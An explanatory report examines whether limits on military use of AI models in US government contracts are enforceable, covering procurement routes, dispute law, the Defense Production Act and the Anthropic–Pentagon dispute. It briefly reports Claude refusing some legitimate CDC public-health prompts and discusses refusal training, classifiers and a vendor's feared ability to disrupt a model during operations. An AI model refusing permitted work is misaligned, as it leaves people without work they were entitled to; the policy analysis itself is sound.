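# Are the safeguards in government AI contracts enforceable? The evidence and the charge of "safety theater"

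## How governments buy AI, and where a safeguard can sit

Governments buy artificial intelligence much as they buy other software. An agency and a supplier sign an agreement covering the price, the service and what the agency may do with the product. Since 2025 these purchases have included frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most of the argument is about purchases by the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

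The sellers say their agreements keep the models out of certain work, above all mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Saying so earns a company goodwill with customers and staff, whether or not the agreement would stop an official who wanted to go ahead. The main sellers are also rivals, so they have reason to praise their own terms and criticize each other's.

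A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic made the subject public. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, OpenAI in June and the others in July (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025). The department then demanded the right to put the models to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to sign without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the government moved to shut Anthropic out of federal work, and OpenAI signed an agreement for the military's classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed that agreement in a memo as "safety theater".

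### Four routes to a government user

Most federal purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's rulebook for contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, lists the forms these purchases take in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). In the most common form, the agency buys a model as ordinary commercial software. The FAR restricts how far an agency can depart from customary market terms, so negotiations start from the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with its models). The agency can ask for wider rights, but the company has to agree and often wants something in return.

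Two shortcuts for buying AI make it hard for agencies to set their own terms. When AI comes as an upgrade to office software that an agency already licenses, as with Microsoft Copilot, the existing licence governs it, and the agency has to reopen the whole deal to get special terms for the AI. When an agency orders from the General Services Administration (GSA) schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals for the whole government, it gets the catalogue's terms and generally cannot override them. A fully negotiated FAR purchase gives officials much more room to write their own terms, but it is slow, and they often avoid it for AI.

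On paper, the ordinary route favors a seller's limits, but it protects them much less in a dispute. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, cites the standard disputes clause in Pentagon contracts under the FAR, which requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is settled. A company that believes the Pentagon has violated its limits must therefore normally keep supplying the model in the meantime. Commercial contracts seldom contain such a clause.

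The 2025 awards instead used "other transaction" (OT) agreements. DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a reference page from the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff, defines the prototype version as an agreement outside the FAR for developing or testing something before the military commits to buying it at scale. Almost everything in an OT is negotiable. According to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), OTs fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which gives ordinary contractors a procedure for claims, so there is no statutory process for disputes. The two sides write their own rules on disputes and on who may end the agreement, when, and at what cost. The guide also suggests that officials consider reserving a right to change terms without the company's consent.

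Tillipman points out that an agency can use this freedom to secure broad rights of use, and a company can use it to add prohibitions that the FAR's standard clauses do not contain. The outcome depends largely on who needs the deal more. The headline figure of $200 million overstates the money at stake because it was a ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of award. Companies the size of Anthropic could afford to lose the money. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic put its annual revenue rate at $14 billion in February 2026.

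The remaining two routes put another company between the developer and the user. In the first, an agency gets the model through a cloud provider or reseller. In 2022, the Pentagon awarded a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Toh and Ayoub 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). A model hosted on such a cloud can reach an agency that has no agreement with the model's developer. In the second, a larger contractor builds the model into its own product. The best-known example is Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System gathers battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) describes Claude running inside Maven on classified networks while Anthropic held a separate OT agreement.

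In that arrangement, Palantir holds the contract with the government, and Anthropic's rights come from a commercial agreement with Palantir. For Anthropic's limits to apply to the officer using the AI, Palantir has to include them in its own contract with the Pentagon. If it doesn't, Anthropic can complain to Palantir but has no contract with the Pentagon to enforce.

Anthropic has used all four routes. It announced its OT agreement in July 2025, in a notice that also described deployments through Palantir and on Amazon's cloud. In October 2026 it made a deal with the GSA that lets agencies buy Claude directly, through resellers and, eventually, on the major cloud platforms, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. One company's rules can therefore bind one government user firmly and another hardly at all, depending on how each user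 obtained the software.

### Three places to put a limit

The most obvious place for a safeguard is the text of the contract. In March 2026 OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence to their agreement under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A contract can also incorporate a usage policy by reference. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reported that, according to OpenAI, its first Pentagon contract required the department to follow OpenAI's usage policies. Without a term like that, the buyer has not agreed to the usage policy.

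Safeguards can also be built into the technology. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and can block them. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that in February 2026 OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" wording for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI service, but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, with its standard guardrails. The contract therefore set hardly any limits on use, but ChatGPT could still refuse requests that the contract allowed.

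Technical limits last only as long as the seller controls the system and does not agree to remove them. Albergotti wrote that Google and xAI had already removed some model-level restrictions for the Pentagon. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a contract document from a freedom-of-information lawsuit described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

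The last place a safeguard can sit is in a company's public statements. These often set red lines, which are uses the company says it will not allow, whatever its contracts contain. The classic example is Google. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven system, in which Google's software picked out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. They warned of damage to Google's brand and its ability to hire. Google's management refused to cancel the contract, and Trope doubts that it had the right to cancel it. But Google did not seek the follow-on work, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared that the company was not developing AI for use in weapons.

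Google dropped its pledge against such uses in 2025, a year after OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" from its own terms, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Both companies could make these changes without anyone else's permission.

OpenAI's post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains all three kinds of limit: an excerpt from the contract, a description of the filters and monitoring OpenAI runs, and a list of red lines. These do not match, because one red line rules out any use of the technology to direct autonomous weapons, while the contract excerpt forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

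### Enforceable and reputational limits

A limit is enforceable if someone can impose it on an unwilling buyer, such as a judge applying a contract or an engineer who controls the servers. A reputational limit holds only while breaking it would damage someone's public standing. Whether a limit appears in a contract does not determine which kind it is. A prohibition in a signed contract is reputational in practice if no court will act on it and no one at the company can block the use. A filter can block the buyer even if no contract mentions it, for as long as the seller keeps it running.

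Reputational limits have some value. Staff protest helped keep Google out of the later stages of Maven. Tillipman attributes the surveillance sentence in OpenAI's contract to public backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI announced the new wording within three days of publishing the original terms. But in both episodes the pressure fell on the seller, over terms or projects that people had heard about. It is hard to see how it would reach a secret use inside a classified network.

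Four questions help to tell the two kinds apart. The first is what the term forbids. Many published terms prohibit only what the law already prohibits, whereas Anthropic wanted to bar two uses even if the government considered them lawful. Tillipman distinguishes a restriction's scope from its enforceability, and a term that adds no new prohibition may still add a remedy. OpenAI could not normally sue over a breach of a citizen's constitutional rights, but if its contract repeats the constitutional rule, it could claim a breach of the contract.

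A safeguard also depends on who decides whether the buyer has broken the term. Tillipman observes that under an "any lawful use" standard, the government is the first interpreter of the law, and often the only one when it matters. The Pentagon sees danger in letting suppliers decide instead. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reported a complaint by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, that restrictions in earlier AI contracts could paralyse military missions in real time. This is a serious objection, since no commander wants a supplier's lawyers ruling on an operation under way. Outside the military, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, also expressed concern, telling The Intercept that companies were gaining a power over warfare that properly belongs to states.

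Outsiders can barely see the terms of these contracts, which makes a breach hard to detect. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies covering its classified systems, and Senator Elizabeth Warren protested in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that it had given virtually no details about the contracts' contents. The Intercept had to sue for the 2025 agreements and their amendments, and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, though the government had yet to hand over their classified-network agreements.

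An OT agreement that pays more than $5 million must give the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, access to records, but the department may withhold a company's proposals and business plans from freedom-of-information requests for five years. Sellers may know little more than the public does about how the military uses their systems. The Intercept noted that when Amodei was asked whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he replied that he did not know. A company that doesn't know how its system was used cannot enforce a limit on targeting, even if the contract is well drafted.

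OpenAI says in its post that it could terminate the contract if the government breached it, as with any contract, but that it does not expect to need to. It has not published the provisions on notice, the government's chance to fix a breach, or disputes, which would determine how quickly it could leave. Tillipman points out that termination withdraws the technology altogether, and only after the use that provoked it has already happened.

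## What a company can do when the US government breaks a contract term

Suppose a company sells a Pentagon office access to its model. The contract forbids the office from using the model to build profiles of people in the United States from location data bought from brokers. On 1 March a company engineer checks the usage logs and finds that the office has been building such profiles for weeks. The company is in a better position than it would be in most real cases, because the term is clear and it can see the logs. Its options still depend heavily on whether it signed a FAR contract or an OT agreement.

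### Making a claim under a FAR contract

Under a FAR contract, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 requires the company to send a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who signed the contract for the agency and administers it, before going to a judge. The U.S. Code allows six years for this from the date the claim "accrues". Under the disputes chapter of the *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten procurement rules, a claim accrues when the company knew, or should have known, of the events that make the government liable. The company must have suffered some injury by then, but not necessarily a financial loss. Misuse that stays hidden for a year or two can therefore still support a claim.

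The standard contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Disputes* (2014), lets a company claim money, an interpretation of the contract or "other relief". If the company wants more than $100,000, someone with authority to bind it must certify that the claim is made in good faith and that the amount is what the company believes the government owes. Setting that amount is awkward here, since the office paid its bills, the model worked, and the company must price a use that it would not have sold at any price. If the company cannot support part of its claim because it misrepresented the facts, it owes the government an amount equal to that part, plus the cost of reviewing it.

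Say the company files a claim on 15 March, asking for $500,000 and a ruling that the contract forbids the profiling. The contracting officer has 60 days, until 14 May, to decide the claim or name a date for the decision. If the officer does neither by then, the claim counts as denied and the company can appeal. The officer works for the agency the company is accusing, and may well conclude that the term doesn't cover the profiling.

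If the officer rejects the claim on 14 May, the U.S. Code's *Contractor's right of appeal from decision by contracting officer* gives the company two options. It can appeal within 90 days, by 12 August, to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a specialist tribunal within the Defense Department, or sue within 12 months in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears the dispute afresh. If it does neither, the officer's decision becomes final. The company may wait more than ten weeks after discovering the contested use before anyone outside the contracting office considers its complaint, and Tillipman expects a final ruling months or years after that use.

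Only a party to the government's contract can file such a claim. A developer that supplies its model to the Pentagon through Palantir's software would have to persuade Palantir to file it, and Palantir has its own business with the Pentagon to protect.

### The duty to keep supplying the model

Meanwhile the company normally has to keep working. The basic disputes clause requires this during disputes that "arise under" the contract, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Obligation to continue performance* (2026) distinguishes from disputes that merely "relate to" it. A claim arises under the contract if one of its ordinary clauses provides the relief the company wants, such as a price adjustment. It merely relates to the contract if only the disputes clause could settle it. If the invented contract bans profiling but sets no consequence for breaking the ban, the company can argue that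 its claim only relates to the contract, and that the company may stop work.

Contracting officers can close this gap by using an alternative version of the clause that covers both kinds of claim. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 33*, which took effect on 1 February 2026, tells Pentagon officers to use that version for missile systems, aircraft and related electronics, and whenever they find continued performance "vital to the national security". That finding would be easy to make for a model on a classified network. The order brought in the rewritten disputes chapter, but according to Holland & Knight's *FAR Overhaul Series* (2025), the process is essentially unchanged in substance.

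According to Mondaq's *Contract Spotlight The Duty to Perform During Disputes*, even the basic clause can require a company to keep working after a material breach by the government, and this duty applies to purchases of commercial products too. Trope points out that officials rate a contractor's performance at least once a year and consult the ratings when they award later contracts, so a company that stops work may damage its chances with other agencies.

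The company's best option is probably to keep the model running and block only the profiling requests. It can argue that it is still performing the contract, because the contract forbids that use. This works only if the company controls the filters, and it may not work for long, because the disputes clause also obliges the company to comply with any decision the contracting officer makes. If the officer decides that the contract allows the profiling, the company risks breaching the contract by continuing to block it.

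### Money, and orders to stop

Tillipman describes the usual remedy as monetary and the whole process as reactive. That suits a shipyard that wants payment for extra work. It does little for a company that objects to the government using its product to profile people, and it doesn't help the people who were profiled.

A request for interpretation could be more useful to the company than money, because a board or court can rule on what the term means for the rest of the contract. But neither the standard clause nor the law's provisions on claims and appeals let the company halt the use in the meantime. The Court of Federal Claims can issue injunctions when a losing bidder challenges an award, but it has no general power to do so for a breach of contract. Ordinary federal courts regularly grant injunctions against the government, but they generally refuse to hear a case that is really a contract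 claim.

To get a quick order, then, the company would have to show that the government broke some law other than the contract. Anthropic won such an order in March 2026, an injunction against its exclusion as a supply chain risk. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the judge found that Anthropic was likely to succeed on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds. That case was about government retaliation, and the invented case involves none. If the profiling is lawful, the company can rely only on its contract.

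### When the agreement is an other transaction

The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements (OTs), because it covers procurement contracts and Congress created OTs as a separate category. If the hypothetical company signed an OT with no terms on disputes, it has no 60-day deadline to enforce against the government and probably no contract appeals board to appeal to.

The company can still sue. Castellano (2019), in *Other Transactions Are Government Contracts*, argues that OTs are contracts with the government in the ordinary sense, whatever Congress calls them. This matters because nobody can sue the United States without its consent, which the Tucker Act gives for claims on its contracts. The Public Contracting Institute (2023) similarly teaches that the Court of Federal Claims should be able to review OT disputes under the Tucker Act, while the boards likely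 cannot. The company would then sue for money in the same court as before, without the preliminary steps.

An OT with no dispute terms gives the company one advantage, because no clause obliges it to keep working. Under ordinary contract law, a serious breach by one side can release the other, so the company might cut off the office as soon as it finds the profiles. But if a court later found that the profiling was permitted or the breach was minor, the company would itself be in breach.

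Most negotiators would specify in the contract how disputes are handled. The Department of Defense's guide advises officials to consider a procedure for escalating disagreements to more senior people, deadlines for raising them, response times and alternatives to litigation. A company with enough bargaining power could ask for much more, such as a requirement that the government suspend any disputed use within a day of notice until a panel with security clearances has ruled. Nothing in the guide rules this out, and it tells officials to assume that a practice is allowed if it serves the government and no law forbids it. But the guide also suggests terms specifying what a company forfeits if it delays, which would hurt a seller that learns of a misuse late.

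These negotiations matter more as OTs spread. According to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, a March 2025 memo from the defense secretary made them a default way to make awards under the Pentagon's software acquisition process. A company's rights can also change if a successful prototype leads to an ordinary production contract. The Contract Disputes Act applies to that new contract, and the standard disputes clause brings back the duty to keep working.

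### Ending the deal

The government has the right to terminate a FAR contract for convenience, which lets it leave almost whenever it likes, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. It normally pays for the work done and the cost of winding down, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work. In the invented case, the office could respond to the complaint by canceling the contract and buying from a competitor that asks for no ban on profiling. The company could still pursue its claim over the past misuse, but it would lose the safeguard. Under an OT, the government has this right only if the agreement provides for it, but officials would rarely sign one without it.

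A company with a FAR contract has no matching right to end it. With an OT, a company can negotiate one, but the Department of Defense's guide discusses it for cases where the technology's commercial value no longer justifies the investment or the government fails to act in time, rather than for misuse. The guide also recommends agreeing in advance on what the government should get if either side leaves, such as repayment of its investment, or the software created during the project and a license to use it. A company that left over misuse could therefore owe the Pentagon money, or the Pentagon could keep using the software.

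Leaving also comes too late to prevent the misuse, and the government might not allow it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. According to Mondaq, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to shut Anthropic out on 27 February 2026, he announced that the company would continue to provide its services for up to six months.

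### The Defense Production Act

The best-known of those powers is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to invoke the act and use Anthropic's software even if the company did not agree.

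The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in the part of the act that Hegseth probably had in mind. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, which it does regularly. It can also force a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but the limits of that power remain largely untested in court.

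The legal answer depends on what the government demands. If it wants the same model without the usage terms, it can argue that the product is unchanged and that its power to set conditions lets it remove the terms. The company can reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it does not offer an unrestricted version to anyone. The regulations help the company here, because they let a supplier refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein calls the question contested but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

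The government would have a harder time making a company retrain a model to remove its refusals. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the law does not clearly allow the government to force a company to make one. The order would also raise the unsettled question of whether training choices are protected speech. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said in Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that he knew of no case in which the government had used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to force a company to provide a product it considered unsafe.

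A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might get within days. The company could therefore get a faster hearing against this drastic power than against an ordinary breach of its contract. Rozenshtein adds that the government does not need to win in court if the threat changes the company's behavior. The threat did not change Anthropic's behavior, and by that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply chain risk designation.

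The act also does not let officials seize a model, because its power to requisition property expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The act needs regular renewal and lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress last extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts but can arguably still place priority orders under existing ones.

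### Who else could act

Only the company can enforce the contract, and it has good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Others could act on the misuse itself, but they would need information that the government or the company holds.

Congress has the strongest tools, since it can subpoena records, question officials under oath and withhold money. To show a breach, it needs both the contract and some record of how the office used the model. These have been difficult to get for members of the minority party, such as Senator Warren, who cannot issue subpoenas on their own. This may soon become easier because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry.

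The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can demand the department's records and investigate unlawful or abusive conduct. In the invented case, the inspector general would first need a reason to look at one office's use of one model. The defense secretary can block inquiries into sensitive operations or intelligence matters, but Congress must then be told.

That reason might come from a whistleblower. Federal law protects employees of defense contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general about lawbreaking or abuse of authority connected with a contract. But an analyst who sees the profiles has probably never read the contract, and the company lawyer who knows its terms may never see the profiles. The protection also may not apply if the profiling is lawful and only the contract forbids it.

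The people in the profiles did not sign the contract and generally cannot sue on it. They could argue that the government violated their constitutional rights, but they would have to know that it had profiled them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so.

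### Can contracts do the work of public law?

Tillipman concludes that the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract", and that contracts are inadequate for that purpose. Part of her argument is that contracts bind only the parties that sign them, so a limit one company wins does not apply to its competitors' models. Officials and companies also negotiate contracts in private, and can amend them in private, without the public deliberation that a statute gets. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes apply whatever a contract contains, but officials and companies are increasingly deciding in these negotiations how those laws apply to AI.

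She also argues that because the company's remedy comes so late, stopping a misuse as it happens depends on the company's technical control, if it has any, and on the government tolerating that control. She adds that the administration is cutting back the FAR, which supplies default rules when the parties have agreed on none, so more depends on each negotiation. She wants Congress and the courts to settle questions about surveillance and lethal targeting.

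The best argument for contract safeguards starts with the fact that contracts can be changed faster than laws. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance wording within days of a public outcry. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a July 2026 Senate motion to take up the annual defense bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and that the Senate had still not begun debating the bill by early November. A contract can also ban a use that no statute forbids, and an OT can include a much faster and stronger dispute procedure than the one Congress wrote in 1978.

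A statute would share some of the problems that Tillipman finds in contracts. Officials would still be the first to interpret it, and secrecy would still hide violations. In the invented case, the engineer with the logs would be the person most likely to notice a violation whether Congress or the contract banned profiling.

Tillipman's argument is strongest on bargaining power. A company gets a suspension right or an independent panel only if the Pentagon needs its model badly enough. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that within 180 days every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. A company that holds out for strong terms can lose the work to one that accepts weaker ones. A statute would stop the government from avoiding limits by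 switching suppliers, because the same ban would apply whichever model it bought. Rozenshtein argues that if Congress had already set rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten it.

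## Anthropic's two prohibitions and the end of its talks with the Pentagon

The US military was using Claude before it had a contract with Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies began using the model in 2024, and that November Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced a partnership to supply it. In March 2025 the Pentagon started running Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, again on partners' platforms. In Fortune, Mathews (2026) described Palantir as the main channel for the department's use of Claude. The direct agreement of July 2025 covered less than these arrangements. It committed Anthropic to working out possible uses with the department and eventually designing a prototype, according to the company's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the ban.

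Anthropic's standard usage policy forbids designing weapons and watching people without their consent, which would rule out much of what a defense or intelligence agency does. The company therefore wrote an addendum that lets government customers use Claude to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence. In its August ruling in that lawsuit, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that by January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

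Both bans are narrower than they sound. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. He objected to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

### Banned, or never included

The Pentagon's own commitments are harder to establish. The Intercept obtained a heavily redacted copy of the July 2025 agreement, and the passages it quoted contain neither limit. They include a plan, common to all four companies' agreements, to refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the papers cast some doubt on the supposed contractual limits. But an autonomous system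 need not be a weapon, so the phrase does not contradict the weapons ban.

The other accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute or without access to the text. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions". But two weeks earlier, Amodei had written that the two uses "have never been included in our contracts with the Department of War". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he inherited 25 pages of things he could not do with the model. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the contract explicitly contained the red lines, but conceded that he had not seen any of its language.

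The court's finding is the best evidence because the government did not dispute it, but the judge was describing a usage policy that the platform partners had accepted. Michael's memo justifying the ban, dated 2 March 2026, also refers to the terms of Anthropic's existing contract with "our Prime contractor". The partners therefore promised Anthropic that they would respect the two limits. It is unclear whether the Pentagon made the same promise, either to those partners or to Anthropic in July 2025.

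Amodei's wording and the complaint's can both be true, since a company may consider any use its policy bans to be outside what it sold. The difference would matter in a lawsuit. If the Pentagon signed a ban, Anthropic could claim a breach. If the agreement only listed the work to be done and left these two uses out, Anthropic would first have to show that the list was meant to be complete. If only Palantir made the promise, Anthropic could bring a claim only against Palantir.

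### What Claude refused

The best-documented case of Claude refusing government work involved neither limit. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. That model's safeguards can detect and sometimes block requests that Anthropic considers harmful, and the model was not tailored to an agency that studies dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government's lawyers later cited the episode against the company, but the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it.

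Anthropic told the court that Claude Gov, the military's version, is less prone to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. It keeps some of the training that shapes the commercial model's behavior, so it may still refuse some requests. Its monitoring program only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The judge described the limits on Pentagon use as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcing them.

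That finding contradicts much of what people believed when the dispute broke out. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced the two limits through its contracts and through safeguards in the model. Thezvi wrote that the military version had classifiers that could reject requests, and that Anthropic engineers working alongside the military could monitor queries. Once in court, Anthropic had a strong reason to play down its control, because the Pentagon's case rested on the fear that the company could sabotage Claude during an operation. But the government had a strong incentive to prove that Anthropic had such control, and it offered no evidence against the company's account.

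There is no public record of Claude or Anthropic stopping the Pentagon from using the model for mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, the two prohibitions had not held back the military's adoption of its models. Some of the wider restrictions may have had more effect. Michael complained that the terms he inherited barred the military from planning kinetic strikes, such as attacks with bombs or missiles. The strongest evidence that the two prohibitions mattered to the Pentagon is how hard it fought to remove them.

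### The missile question and the Venezuela raid

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and permit "all lawful uses", and later extended the demand to every deployment of Claude. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Much of the negotiation consisted of hypothetical cases. Michael described a swarm of hundreds of drones attacking a base at night, too many for people to shoot down, and he recalls Anthropic granting an exception for it. He then asked about hypersonic missiles that would leave 90 seconds to react. By his account, Anthropic answered that this might also be an exception, but that the Pentagon should call each time it needed one. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange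 over missile attacks* that the answer, given in early December, outraged Michael. Anthropic called his version "patently false". Michael repeated the substance of his account in a sworn declaration and told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm it.

If Michael is right, Anthropic's flexibility hurt it more than a rigid ban would have. Commanders can plan around a fixed rule, but exceptions granted by telephone give the supplier a say in live operations. Michael's memo accused Anthropic of demanding such an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The judge noted that this accusation rested on the company's offer to make exceptions, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits themselves.

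In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid. NPR said in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) that it had not confirmed this. Afterwards an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. According to Michael, the executive wanted classified information and implied that the raid might have broken Anthropic's terms, and that Anthropic might withdraw the software or add a guardrail. This worried a senior Palantir executive, who told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied this account and said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners.

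The court's order does not name the operation, but the details match. The judge found that the record did not show whether the executive's question was about Claude's competence, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and no one disputed that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to the use.

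The Pentagon's accounts of the terms are hard to reconcile. In his memo, Michael wrote that the terms clearly permitted the use that Anthropic had questioned. Three days later he told Pirate Wires that planning a kinetic strike with Claude would violate the terms, and the raid involved kinetic strikes. Anthropic had loosened its restrictions over time, so he may have been describing an older version of them. Nobody has shown that the raid broke either of the two limits.

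Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that the episode left Michael afraid that a refusal or an outage in the next raid could put troops at risk. Claude was then the only model cleared for classified work. Michael took the problem to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and began bringing in OpenAI and xAI so that the Pentagon would have several suppliers, all on the same terms.

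### Who decides, and on what grounds

Michael argued that he could not predict every exception that a department of three million people might need. He also cited Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would rely partly on weapons in space and would leave no time for a person to identify a target and fire. He considered the surveillance limit a distraction, saying that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business and that AI companies themselves bought databases and scraped the internet on a massive scale. The department also said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. The statement about targeting is hard to reconcile with Michael's case for automated missile defense, unless the department meant only decisions to attack people.

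Hegseth objected on principle, accusing Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to unelected executives. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, the company was declining to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

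Amodei's argument about weapons was technical. Models like Claude make mistakes, can state false information confidently, and may give different answers to the same prompt. Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude to kill without human oversight. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but said the department had not taken up the offer.

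He argued that the law on surveillance was out of date. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of a person's life, and can do this for the whole population. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this surveillance.

The Pentagon's objection on principle is stronger against the surveillance argument than against the weapons argument. A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough to choose targets, but it is up to Congress to decide whether the government should be able to buy location records without a warrant. Amodei pointed out that the practice has met opposition from both parties in Congress. Still, a company does not overrule Congress by declining to take part in something legal. The Pentagon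 could have ended the arrangement and hired a competitor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

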